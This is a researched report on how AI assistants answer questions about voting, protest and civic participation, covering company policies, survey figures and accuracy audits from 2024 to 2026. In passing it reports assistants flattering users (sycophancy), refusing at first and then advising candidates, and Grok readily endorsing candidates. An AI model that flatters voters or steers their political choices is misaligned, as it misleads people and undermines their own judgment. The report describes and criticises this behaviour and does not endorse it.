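# How AI Assistants Should Answer Questions About Voting, Protest and Other Civic Participation

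## What do people ask AI assistants about politics, and what can an assistant do in reply?

An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a product that answers people in conversation using a large language model, a program that produces text after training on a very large body of writing. Well-known examples include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI. People mostly use them to look things up and to get work done, but some also ask for help with civic matters, such as how to register, whom to vote for, whether to join a march, or how to word a letter to the council. In the past, people took such questions to an election office, a newspaper, a party canvasser or a friend, and knew roughly what to expect from each. An election clerk would give them the deadline without discussing the candidates, while a canvasser would mainly talk about the candidates. An assistant can do all of these jobs in one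 conversation, so the company behind it has to decide which ones it should do.

### Six kinds of question

The simplest are voting-logistics questions, which are about how, when or where to register or vote, and who is eligible. A typical example is "Where is my closest polling location in Arizona?" This follows the wording in *AI and Elections* (2026), a test of ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries by States United, a US pro-democracy organisation.

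Other voters want help choosing a candidate. Before California's 2026 primary, Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County, sent Claude a photo of her ballot and asked, "So, who do I vote for here?" Her story appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times.

The remaining four kinds of request have less to do with election day, and the examples here are invented. On protest, a student might ask whether Saturday's march has a permit and whether going is wise for someone on a visa. On petitions and letters to officials, a parent might ask for a letter to the county commissioners opposing the closure of a library branch. In a local dispute, a shopkeeper might ask how to stop the council from turning the parking spaces outside the shop into a cycle lane. For a group decision, the secretary of a tenants' association might paste in forty members'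 comments and ask for a proposal that most of them could accept.

What makes an answer good depends heavily on the kind of question. A question about a registration deadline has one right answer, which a public office has published. Nobody can say which candidate is right for Taylor without knowing what she wants from a mayor. The shopkeeper has opponents who aren't part of the conversation, and the tenants' secretary is asking on behalf of people who disagree with one another. The question about the march involves both a point of law and a personal decision.

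### From refusal to encouragement

Suppose a resident asks about a ballot measure that would raise the local sales tax to pay for a bus line. Going from the least involved reply to the most, the assistant could:

- refuse, and say that it does not discuss ballot measures;
- redirect, with a link to the county's official voter guide;
- state facts, such as the size of the tax and the date of the vote;
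- compare options, with the consequences of a yes and a no and the main arguments for each;
- advise, for instance that a yes fits someone who takes the bus every day;
- draft a text, such as a letter to the local paper for or against;
- act for the user, by filling in the request for a postal ballot or sending the letter;
- encourage the user to take part, by urging the resident to vote or to turn up at a hearing that the question never mentioned.

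The replies are ordered by how large a role the assistant takes, which is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. A wrong date can keep someone from voting, while a draft letter may be harmless. Encouragement takes little work, but it comes last because the assistant adds a purpose that did not come from the user.

A redirect can accompany an answer or replace it. In States United's test, ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88.2% of its replies about polling places but in only 33.6% of its replies to the other questions. States United's explanation is that the assistants could not match a voter's address to a precinct map, so the official lookup tool was the only responsible answer.

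Assistants' replies tend to move along the scale during real conversations. Claude at first declined Taylor's question. When she asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options, it sent her voter guides, described each race, and eventually advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, to stop a Republican candidate. In Atlanta, Chris Johnson asked ChatGPT which candidate in the Republican primary for governor was the most libertarian. It resisted until he told it to go by the candidates' voting history, then suggested Brad Raffensperger. Both voters wanted the same thing throughout, but they got an answer only after asking a narrower question that included a criterion. A test that asked only their opening questions would have recorded two refusals.

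Comparing candidates is especially hard to separate from advising a voter. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia, through an hours-long session about his ballot. ChatGPT told him that it should not tell him how to vote but could investigate the candidates by criteria he chose. That offer sounds like comparison, but if a voter then asks who meets the criteria best, the reply names a candidate. An answer that names, ranks or favours a candidate or party for the user is voting advice, whoever set the criteria.

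### How an answer comes about

Suppose a state moved its registration deadline forward by five days this spring, and in September a voter asks an assistant for the deadline.

The first stage is training, in which the model learns from text gathered up to a cutoff date. If the law changes a deadline after that date, the training text contains only the old one. The model may also give the old deadline if the change came shortly before the cutoff, because years of web pages repeat the old rule and only a few carry the new one. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a test of six models by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found that every model gave some rules or dates from past elections as current. Training can also introduce slant, through the mix of texts and through further training in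 which developers reward some answers over others. The habit of declining political questions also comes from training. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that the companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources, which makes the resulting biases hard for outsiders to know.

The product puts a system prompt before the voter's question. This is a set of standing instructions from the maker that the user normally does not see. It may contain today's date, rules about tone, or an order to send voters to official sites. If the date is missing or wrong, the assistant can answer a question about the next election with details of the last one. A slanted sentence in the system prompt would affect every conversation at once, so editing the prompt is the quickest way for a maker to introduce or remove a bias. The product may also add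 notes from the user's earlier chats. Outsiders who test models through the programming interface for developers can miss these additions. De la Fuente and colleagues queried five of their six models that way, and they warn that the consumer apps may carry instructions, filters and election safeguards that the interface lacks.

Many assistants then search the web. The system sends a query to a search engine and adds the text of the pages it finds to the model's input, and the model then writes its answer. This is the main remedy for an old cutoff date, but it works only as well as the pages it finds. In the example, the search might return the state's own site with the new deadline, a news story from 2024 with the old one, or a page about another state. Of the 3,481 links that States United collected, 41.5% led to state and local government sites and 12.3% to Wikipedia, which anyone can edit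 and which dominated the answers about candidates. Those answers were often incomplete, particularly in Arizona, where at least nine people were running for governor and filing was still open. A system that searches only occasionally will be out of date when the list of candidates changes every week.

Search can also tilt an answer unintentionally. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the New York Times that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that campaign strategists have noticed and begun to publish more material in formats that chatbots tend to draw on, such as bullet points. In Adam Johnson's session, ChatGPT listed several of Senator Shelley Moore Capito's immigration positions but had little on her opponent, Rachel Fetty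 Anderson, who had less detailed material available. It declined to fill the gap with generic Democratic positions, which was honest but still left Johnson with a fuller picture of one candidate than of the other.

An assistant's maker can bypass the open web by using a data feed from a partner, such as an election authority or news agency, that supplies dates, candidate lists or results directly. Velez would prefer something like this, a curated and verified database of political information. A feed makes errors less likely, but the partner may still enter data late, or the software may match a voter to the wrong county. Whoever compiles the database also decides which candidates and issues it covers.

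The model writes its reply one word or fragment of a word at a time, and it can make mistakes even when its source material is good. It may mix up two states' rules, or give the deadline for online registration and leave out the earlier one for registration by post. The user's wording can also affect the reply, because assistants show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the person they are talking to. David Rand of Cornell University, who used AI himself to choose between school board candidates, remarked that it tends to present the candidates from the voter's perspective.

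The last element is what the product shows around the reply. A banner linking to an official voting site does not depend on the model's text, so it can correct a wrong deadline, provided that the software recognises the question as one about voting and the voter clicks. The product can also withhold the model's text. On or around 2 February 2026, in the middle of States United's test, Google's search began to replace its written AI summaries for election questions with lists of links. The summaries had averaged 224.5 words, and 55.6% of them mentioned a state election site. The lists had more links, an average of 9.6 against 3.7, but did not indicate which one to trust. On the scale of replies, Google had gone from stating facts to a rather poor redirect, and a voter would have had no way to know that anything had changed.

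### How many people ask

In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 U.S. adults in February and found that 49% use chatbots and 24% use them daily. Of all adults, 42% use chatbots to search for information and 13% get news from them.

Far fewer people use chatbots for election information. Pew surveyed another 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October, about two weeks before the midterms, and Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported that 8% were using them this way. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, gives the breakdown. Among those users, 76% had looked for candidates' positions and 71% had checked something they had heard or read elsewhere. Forty percent had asked about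 registration, polling places or postal voting, and the same share had wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. Each of these 40% groups is about 3% of all adults. The sample included only 427 people who used chatbots for election information, so the margin of error on each 40% figure is nearly six points either way.

The 8% figure is probably lower than the share of people who saw AI answers about the election. Pew asked before the last two weeks of the campaign, when many voters make up their minds. It also asked about chatbots, and someone who reads an AI summary while looking up a polling place on Google may not think of it as a chatbot. In the February survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results.

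Surveys with broader questions get larger numbers. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults in April, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% do at least sometimes. In the same poll, 63% were not comfortable with getting a chatbot's help in choosing a candidate for the midterms.

Estimates of how many British voters use chatbots for politics depend on how the question is worded. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after the general election of July 2024. When asked where they had got political information, 9% named chatbots. When asked what they had used chatbots for, 32% of chatbot users chose current affairs or political issues, which comes to 13% of all eligible voters. The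 13% is widely cited as the share who used AI for their electoral choice, though the category would also include someone who asked about a strike.

By the spring of 2026 the numbers were higher. Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen (2026), in *How AI is shaping elections*, found that 20.3% of 2,137 UK adults get political information from chatbots, and they suggest that this use may have more than doubled since 2024. However, 93.1% of their respondents had ever used a chatbot, compared with roughly 41% in the 2024 survey, so part of the rise may come from a sample of unusually keen users. Even in this sample, only 4.5% had used AI to help decide a vote. A poll for the think tank Demos, which surveyed 2,005 UK adults around the May elections (Opinium, *AI, elections and online misinformation*, 2026), also found that one in five used AI for election information. Its list of AI services included Google's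 search summaries (Lepper, *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates*, 2026).

The closest match to Pew's question comes from Scotland, where *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the week before the Scottish Parliament election in May. Some 71% of respondents had never used a chatbot for election purposes, about one in ten had used one to research policies or candidates, and 7% had used one to help decide their vote, rising to 13% among people aged 16 to 24. In the Netherlands, AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports on 1,220 people surveyed before the October 2025 election. It found that 10% thought they were likely to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues, and 77% thought it unlikely. Younger people were again more likely to use AI this way, with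 17.2% of those under 35 expecting to ask, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. The share who followed through could be lower than these stated intentions, or higher if some people were embarrassed to admit the plan.

A few percent of adults, and perhaps one in eight of the youngest voters, have used an assistant to help decide how to vote. These surveys have no figures for questions about protest, petitions and letters, local disputes or group decisions. Luettgau and colleagues listed "writing or translation" as a separate use, so a request for help with a letter to a member of parliament could just as well be counted there.

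## What do the companies tell their assistants to do?

AI companies publish their rules on politics in several documents. A behaviour specification describes how the model should answer, and the company uses it in training. A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with the product, and the company can close the account of anyone who breaks it. Before a big election, some companies also announce what they have changed. If a resident wants a letter about the bus-line tax, the specification affects whether the assistant will argue one side, and the usage policy affects whether the resident may send the letter to ten thousand voters.

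Published rules show what a company intends, but assistants do not always follow them. OpenAI concedes in its behaviour specification, the *Model Spec* (2025), that its released models do not yet fully match the document. Anthropic's equivalent for Claude, *Claude’s constitution*, contains a similar warning.

### OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ranks the rules in its Model Spec by authority. Nobody outside the company, including developers who build products on its models, can override a root-level rule. A user-level default holds until a user or developer explicitly asks for something else.

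The central rule of OpenAI's section on contested subjects, "Seek the truth together", is that the assistant must not steer the user to pursue its own agenda. Steering includes manipulating the user, leaving out a viewpoint, and refusing to engage with a controversial topic. OpenAI counts the last two because it thinks silence on a divisive issue tacitly endorses the status quo. If someone asks whether taxes on the wealthy should rise, ChatGPT should give the best case for each side without taking one. The sides need not get equal space, because ChatGPT should give each position attention according to how widely people accept it and how good the evidence for it is.

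Balance is a default that users and developers can override. A user who asks for an argument for limiting city buildings to three storeys should get one, without a lecture on urban growth. A developer can have the model answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the person using the product may not know about the instruction. In ChatGPT, OpenAI does not allow outside customisation to bias answers in ways that could keep users from forming an informed opinion.

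A root-level rule bans targeted persuasion. ChatGPT may write a speech for a general audience on why Candidate X is the best choice, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a 41-year-old man who is leaning towards Candidate X mentions his two daughters and his interest in AI, and asks the assistant to change his view. ChatGPT should decline to tailor its persuasion to him, but offer information on the subjects he cares about and the general case for the other candidate. OpenAI argues that otherwise anyone could get round the ban by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. The distinction is fine, since the approved reply still takes its topics from what the man said about himself.

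These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenage users, but no change to the rules on politics.

OpenAI's rules for campaigns are stricter than its rules for conversation. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which OpenAI updated two weeks before the US midterms, forbids using the company's products for "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaign staff may still use ChatGPT for internal briefings, planning, translation and everyday writing. OpenAI accepts no political advertisements. It also forbids election interference and demobilisation (discouraging people from voting or taking part). If someone asks for an image that may discourage voting, ChatGPT is supposed to draw it as a cartoon so that people are less likely to mistake it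 for a photograph.

It is hard to tell from these documents how much political writing OpenAI permits. The company does not say how many messages count as "scaled". Bernard (2026) points out in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that OpenAI's formal usage policy is broader and bans any use for political campaigning. According to the Model Spec, the policy also covers lobbying, which could include a parent's letter to the county commissioners about a library. Since the Model Spec approves writing a speech for a candidate, ChatGPT would probably write the parent's letter too, but these rules do not make clear whether the letter is allowed.

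### Anthropic

Anthropic trains Claude to give different political viewpoints equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), this principle comes from Claude's constitution. During training, the company rewards replies that reflect the principle, and it includes the principle in the system prompt of every conversation on Claude.ai. Taken literally, this standard differs from OpenAI's because it would give a minor party's tax plan as careful a treatment as a major party's, however few people support it.

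The rules for users have changed a great deal since 2024. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) prohibited promoting any candidate, party, issue or position. It also prohibited lobbying, including direct communication with officials, which on a literal reading ruled out the parent's letter about the library. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced the blanket ban, effective that September, with narrower restrictions on deception, disruption of democratic processes and the targeting of voters. The company had adopted the ban because nobody knew how AI-written content would affect democratic processes, and it still took that risk seriously. However, users had complained that the ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing.

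The latest version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, nine days after the midterms, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the document. Most of the policy's political rules now depend on whether someone is being deceived. Users may not engage in astroturfing, which means making an organised campaign look like the spontaneous voice of many citizens, or send mass automated messages to voters or officials while hiding that a machine produced them. A campaign may format its web pages so that chatbots can read them easily, but it may not plant the same claims on a network of supposedly unconnected sites. The section on democratic processes does not mention voter targeting, which Anthropic had singled out in 2025 and which OpenAI bans at root level.

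The two companies also differ on discouraging voters. Anthropic forbids suppressing turnout or discouraging legitimate participation "through deception or intimidation", so Claude could presumably help an opposition activist write an honest essay calling for a boycott of a rigged election. OpenAI (2024) barred applications that discourage voting, and gave the claim that a vote is meaningless as an example. Its 2026 announcement bans demobilising voters, with no exception for honest argument, so ChatGPT might refuse to help the same activist.

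Anthropic tests whether its models follow its election rules, and in April 2026 it published results for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The main test pairs 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, with 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content or civic engagement resources. A model that refused everything would therefore fail half the test. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 99.8% of the time. In longer simulated conversations that imitated the steps of a covert influence operation, the figures fell to 94% for Opus 4.7 and 90% for Sonnet 4.6.

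Anthropic designed this test around its own policy, so the high scores show that Claude usually follows the policy, but they don't show whether the policy permits and prohibits the right things. The policy has also changed since 2024, when it would have prohibited some of the campaign content that counted as legitimate in 2026.

Another test measured how often Claude searched the web when asked about elections. For the midterms, Anthropic used more than 200 questions on subjects such as candidates, voting procedures and dates, each in three variations. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. Anthropic concludes that people asking about the midterms consistently get up-to-date information. That is a little generous, because the models did not search in 5% to 8% of cases. Some of the questions need current information, such as one sample that asks which candidates have officially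 filed to run.

### From links to answers

In 2024, assistants usually answered questions about voting logistics by referring people to another source. OpenAI arranged with the National Association of Secretaries of State for ChatGPT to send Americans who asked where or how to vote to CanIVote.org. ChatGPT did so in about a million replies in the month before the presidential election. On election day and the day after, it also gave about two million replies encouraging people who asked for results to check news sources such as the Associated Press (AP) and Reuters. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* describes a pop-up that offered Claude users in the European Union a link to the European Parliament's elections site. Google withheld AI answers about elections.

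By the autumn of 2026, ChatGPT was giving Americans registration deadlines and polling places directly, with links to official sources to check against. The information comes from Democracy Works, a US nonprofit that compiles election data with state and local officials. The data cover federal, state and local elections, down to school boards, in jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people, according to Democracy Works (2026). Someone asking about a village council race may therefore still depend on what a web search finds. The data include voting locations, identification rules and ballot information, and the nonprofit updates them if, for example, an emergency forces a polling place to move on election day. OpenAI also added live vote counts from the AP in the United States and Brazil.

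OpenAI has become less explicit about whether ChatGPT should recommend candidates. In 2024 it said it had worked to stop ChatGPT from recommending them, even to users who asked outright. Its 2026 announcement does not repeat this. OpenAI now promises that ChatGPT will be objective by default, "with the user in control". This leaves more room for sessions like Adam Johnson's, in which he set the criteria and ChatGPT did the research.

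Anthropic uses the same nonprofit differently. When someone asks Claude.ai about registration, polling places, election dates or the ballot, a banner appears with a link to TurboVote, a voter information service run by Democracy Works. Claude also answers the question, and the voter has to notice if its answer conflicts with TurboVote's information. Bernard notes that the sample banner includes a warning that Claude's information may be out of date.

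Google eased its limits on AI answers about elections in stages. By February 2026, it had replaced its AI summaries on election questions with lists of links. When Bernard ran a quick test in June, ordinary search still left out AI text on elections, but the Gemini app and AI Mode, a conversational form of search, were answering. On 9 September, Richardson (2026), a Google vice president, announced in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that Google was rolling out election tools in all its main AI products, including the summaries above ordinary search results. The tools get polling places and deadlines from state and local governments and Democracy Works, and results from the AP. Richardson does not say why Google gave up its earlier caution, how Gemini should compare candidates, or whether it may recommend one.

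OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all now rely on Democracy Works for at least part of their US voting information, so an error in its data could reach users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude's banner at once. Voters in other countries get less. OpenAI offers them better web search with source links, and as of April Anthropic planned a banner for Brazil and hoped to add other countries later.

The companies attribute the change mostly to demand and better technology. OpenAI points out that people already ask ChatGPT how to register and where to vote, in whatever language they prefer. It adds that ChatGPT can now search the web and link to its sources. Anthropic argues that models can be "a positive force for the democratic process" if they answer accurately and impartially.

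Political pressure in the United States pushed in the same direction. When Anthropic publicised its work on even-handedness in November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against what it called "woke AI". Bernard observes that OpenAI and Anthropic both mark a model down in their tests for political bias if it refuses to discuss certain political topics. He finds it far from obvious that refusing is a sign of bias, unless one views it in light of the American right's complaints about censorship. A company that had redirected voters out of caution in 2024 therefore had a new reason to answer them by 2026. It is hard to say how much this pressure mattered, because new data feeds and better search had also removed much of the practical reason to send people elsewhere.

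### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Other large companies have published much less. Bernard reviewed their public statements in June 2026, five months before the midterms. Meta's statement on the elections covered labels for AI-generated advertising and action against deceptive influence campaigns, but it didn't mention safeguards for its assistant, Meta AI, or its Llama language models. Llama's usage policy does forbid creating or promoting disinformation.

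Microsoft did not appear to have updated its commitments from the previous election cycle. In 2023 it had mentioned partnerships to bring reliable election sources to its search engine Bing, whose results include AI-written text. xAI, the maker of Grok, had no clear election policy, and Bernard cites a report in the San Francisco Standard that Grok will readily endorse candidates.

These companies may have internal rules or system prompt instructions that they do not publish. But a voter who gets an endorsement from Grok cannot tell whether xAI intended it, and researchers have no stated standard to test Meta AI against. Published commitments can also lapse. Perplexity, an AI search company, opened an election hub in November 2024 with data from the AP and Democracy Works, but the hub was no longer active by June 2026.

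### What the rules leave open

The companies have written far more about discouraging voters than about encouraging them. OpenAI prohibits using any of its products for "eroding participation in civic processes." But in their 2026 election announcements, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't instruct their assistants either to urge people to vote or to avoid doing so. If a user asks ChatGPT only for the registration deadline, adding a line about the importance of voting might count as having an agenda of its own under the Model Spec. Similarly, OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative.

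The nonprofit Democracy Works does encourage people to make a plan to vote, and it counted 13.5 million TurboVote reminders for the 2026 midterms. A Claude user who clicks on the banner therefore moves from an assistant with no published instruction on encouraging people to vote to a service that exists to help them do it. This may suit the companies, since even neutral support for elections can be politically risky. In 2020 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and his wife, Priscilla Chan, made what Bernard calls a politically neutral donation for election infrastructure, and Donald Trump later threatened Zuckerberg with jail over it.

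None of the three announcements mentions protest. The closest rules are about breaking the law or disrupting official business. OpenAI's models should not help a user who shows an intention to do something illicit, and Anthropic prohibits facilitating "the disruption of electoral or civic processes". Neither rule prevents an assistant from helping a student who asks whether Saturday's march has a permit. The rules are harder to apply to a plan to occupy the council chamber until the members postpone a vote. Anthropic's examples of disruption involve voting systems, vote counting and certification, so it is unclear whether disrupting a council meeting counts.

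Another rule may apply if the student with a visa asks a legal charity's chatbot about going on a march, instead of asking Claude directly. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review legal advice to an individual before a customer's product delivers it. The charity would need a lawyer or similarly qualified adviser to check the answer, which might not happen until after the march.

The closest guidance on local disputes is a few examples in the Model Spec. In these examples, ChatGPT should give a Toronto resident the phone number of the mayor's office but not the mayor's personal mobile number, and should argue for a building-height limit if asked. The shopkeeper who wants to stop a cycle lane could expect similar help with contacting officials and arguing against the lane. But the examples do not show whether ChatGPT should raise the cyclists' side unasked, or what it should do with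 a claim about the cyclists that it cannot check.

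## How accurate are assistants on elections?

In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and other experts met to grade five AI models' answers to questions voters might ask. AI Democracy Projects (2024), a joint venture of the news outlet Proof News and a research lab at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, organised the meeting. The experts judged 51% of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful, according to VOA. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, with one in five answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 wrote that Californians could vote by text message, according to the organisers' account in the Las Vegas Sun. PBS reported that four of the five models gave Nevada voters a registration deadline weeks before election day, although the state has allowed same-day registration since 2019.

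Meta complained that the testers had used Llama 2 through the developer interface, whereas the public would have used Meta AI. A spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless". The testers had acknowledged the difference, and Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* argues that many apps run on these interfaces, so voters may encounter the models without knowing it.

Newer models have since replaced all five, and many assistants now search the web, so the 51% figure is out of date. Failure rates published in 2026 range from 0% to 90%, mainly because the people who run audits (tests in which outsiders ask assistants a fixed set of questions and grade the answers) still disagree about which product to test and what counts as an error.

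### Correct but incomplete

States United audited ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries twice. In September and October 2025, its researchers asked how to register in six states and when those states' primary and general elections were. They found a factual error in 8.2% of ChatGPT's 281 replies and 6.9% of Google's 216. In January and February 2026, they asked a longer list of questions in three states. They checked the factual claims against official state election sites and found no errors in 402 replies.

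The improvement is probably real, but the two rounds are not directly comparable because the questions changed and the number of states fell by half. At least 79 of the 402 replies were Google's bare lists of links, which contained only nine words of text and mentioned no deadlines, so they had little chance to be wrong. That leaves at most 323 written answers. Even if these were all independent, finding no errors in them would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1%. The researchers asked the same few dozen questions repeatedly, so the answers were not independent and the true rate could be higher.

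Many of the correct answers were incomplete. ChatGPT omitted at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its replies about races for governor, 35.7% of those about attorney general and 28.6% of those about secretary of state. Google's written summaries omitted at least one in 43% to 44% of cases for each office. Every list of candidates for governor of Arizona was incomplete on both products, compared with 44.4% of the lists for Pennsylvania. Voters cannot tell from such a list that anyone is missing, and the replies almost never linked to the state's record of who had filed. Across all questions, ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 39.4% of its replies.

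Luis Lozada, the head of Democracy Works, said in States United's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026) that "being accurate and being useful are two different bars." Lozada has an interest in the matter, because Democracy Works supplies the data feed he recommends as the remedy. Some of the gaps in the assistants' answers would also have closed without the feed, because candidates were still filing in Arizona when the researchers asked.

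### When the rules have changed

De la Fuente and colleagues set a harder test in June 2026. They chose ten states, partly because election rules there had recently changed or were in dispute. For each state they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions, such as whether someone else may return your ballot. They asked the free default models of OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta these questions in English and Spanish, with web search enabled.

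Before grading, the graders compiled verified answers to compare with the replies. These included the deadlines, exceptions and pending legal changes that a voter would need to know. They marked a reply as incomplete if its main point was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong in some other way. The outdated and otherwise wrong answers, about 12% of the total, could have misled a voter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave an accurate and complete answer 89% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 84% of the time. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%.

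The worst results came from questions about rules that had changed. Arizona lets voters "cure" a postal ballot by confirming their identity if officials find that the signature does not match the one on file. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days after election day, instead of the 2026 deadline of five calendar days. In Pennsylvania, every model warned in at least one language that officials could reject a ballot solely because the date on the envelope was missing or incorrect, although a court had ruled this out in 2025. When nearly all models make the same mistake, the new rule is probably hard to find online. In Ohio, by contrast, between 30% and 83% of answers were accurate and complete, depending on the model, so the information was available to a good enough model.

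The models also did better when a question named the exact rule. Utah asks postal voters for a four-digit identification number, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Three broader questions about postal voting produced 36 answers, of which only 9 mentioned the four digits, and 4 of those 9 explained the signature check. Voters who already knew about the rule were therefore the most likely to get a full answer.

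These figures probably somewhat understate how accurate assistants were by November. The ten states were harder than average, and the June answers may not fully reflect the Democracy Works data that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding.

### The gap between English and Spanish

On average, 71% of answers were accurate and complete in English, compared with 55% in Spanish. GPT-5.5 scored only 7 percentage points lower in Spanish, but Meta's Muse Spark dropped from 61% to 38%. Gemini, the second-best model in English, dropped by more than 20 points, so a model that does well in English may not do well in Spanish.

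About 64% of the overall decline came from answers that got the main point right but left out a deadline, an exception or a way of proving identity. When asked in Spanish whether people could vote by mail in a given state, the models gave an accurate and complete answer 42% of the time, 35 percentage points less often than in English. Literal translation added to the confusion, for instance by blurring the difference between a polling place and a county election office.

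A failure to search may explain part of the gap between Spanish and English answers. Answers without citations, which the model probably wrote without searching, were complete only a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time in Spanish. Length does not explain the gap, because the Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that the gap is unlikely to close on its own as models improve, because the models mostly have the knowledge but leave it out. They recommend that developers hold answers in other languages to the same standard of completeness as those in English.

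### Whole ballots and political news

Writing a voter guide is harder than answering a question about postal voting, because the assistant must first work out which races are on one person's ballot. For the Washington Post investigation *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for guides to addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. They found that 48% of the guides did not name the address's congressional district, and 22% of those that did named the wrong one.

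Some guides had worse errors. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026. Claude told a Wyoming voter that it could "confirm" a Senate contest between two people who were actually running for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT gave the wrong congressional district, which it took from a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner was surprised that anyone had cited it and has since corrected the page.

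OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced their partnerships with Democracy Works by then. OpenAI replied that it fixes problems when it learns of them, and that ChatGPT shows its sources so people can judge their reliability. The Burke County voter could have seen the source, but would have needed to know the right district to spot the error. Google said AI Mode checks its claims against trusted data. Amazon identified the cause of Alexa's errors and paused the assistant's ability to make voter guides.

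Forum AI is an organisation that has experts judge chatbots' answers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The newsletter Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, gives a clear partisan lean and a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet as examples of failures.

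By subtraction, about 54% of election answers failed without containing a factual error. Whether those answers would have harmed a voter depends on how well the experts judged slant and sources, which is much harder to check than a date. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports Forum AI's most worrying result, that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried mistakes.

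### How 0% and 90% can both be right

The figures below come from different tasks and different definitions of failure.

| Audit | Task | What counts as a failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, second round | Basic voting questions in three states | A false factual claim | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Procedural questions in ten states, in English | A wrong or outdated answer | 12% |
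| de la Fuente and colleagues | The same questions | A wrong, outdated or incomplete answer | 29% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Voter guides that named a congressional district | The wrong district | 22% |
| Schaul and Duncan | All voter guides | No district named | 48% |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | Election questions | At least one factual error | 36% |
| States United, second round | ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor | A missing candidate | 88.9% |
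| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | Election questions | A failure on accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |

Suppose an assistant tells an Arizona voter that they can fix a mismatched signature by contacting the county, and links to a news story, but doesn't mention the deadline. States United's accuracy check would find no false claim. De la Fuente and colleagues would mark the answer as incomplete, because the voter might call too late. Forum AI's experts might pass it or fail it, depending on what they thought of the news outlet.

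The failure rate for one set of answers also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In the data of de la Fuente and colleagues, the rate in English is 6% if only plainly wrong answers count, 12% if outdated answers count too, and 29% if incomplete ones are also included. With all three included, the rate in Spanish is 45%, and 62% for Muse Spark.

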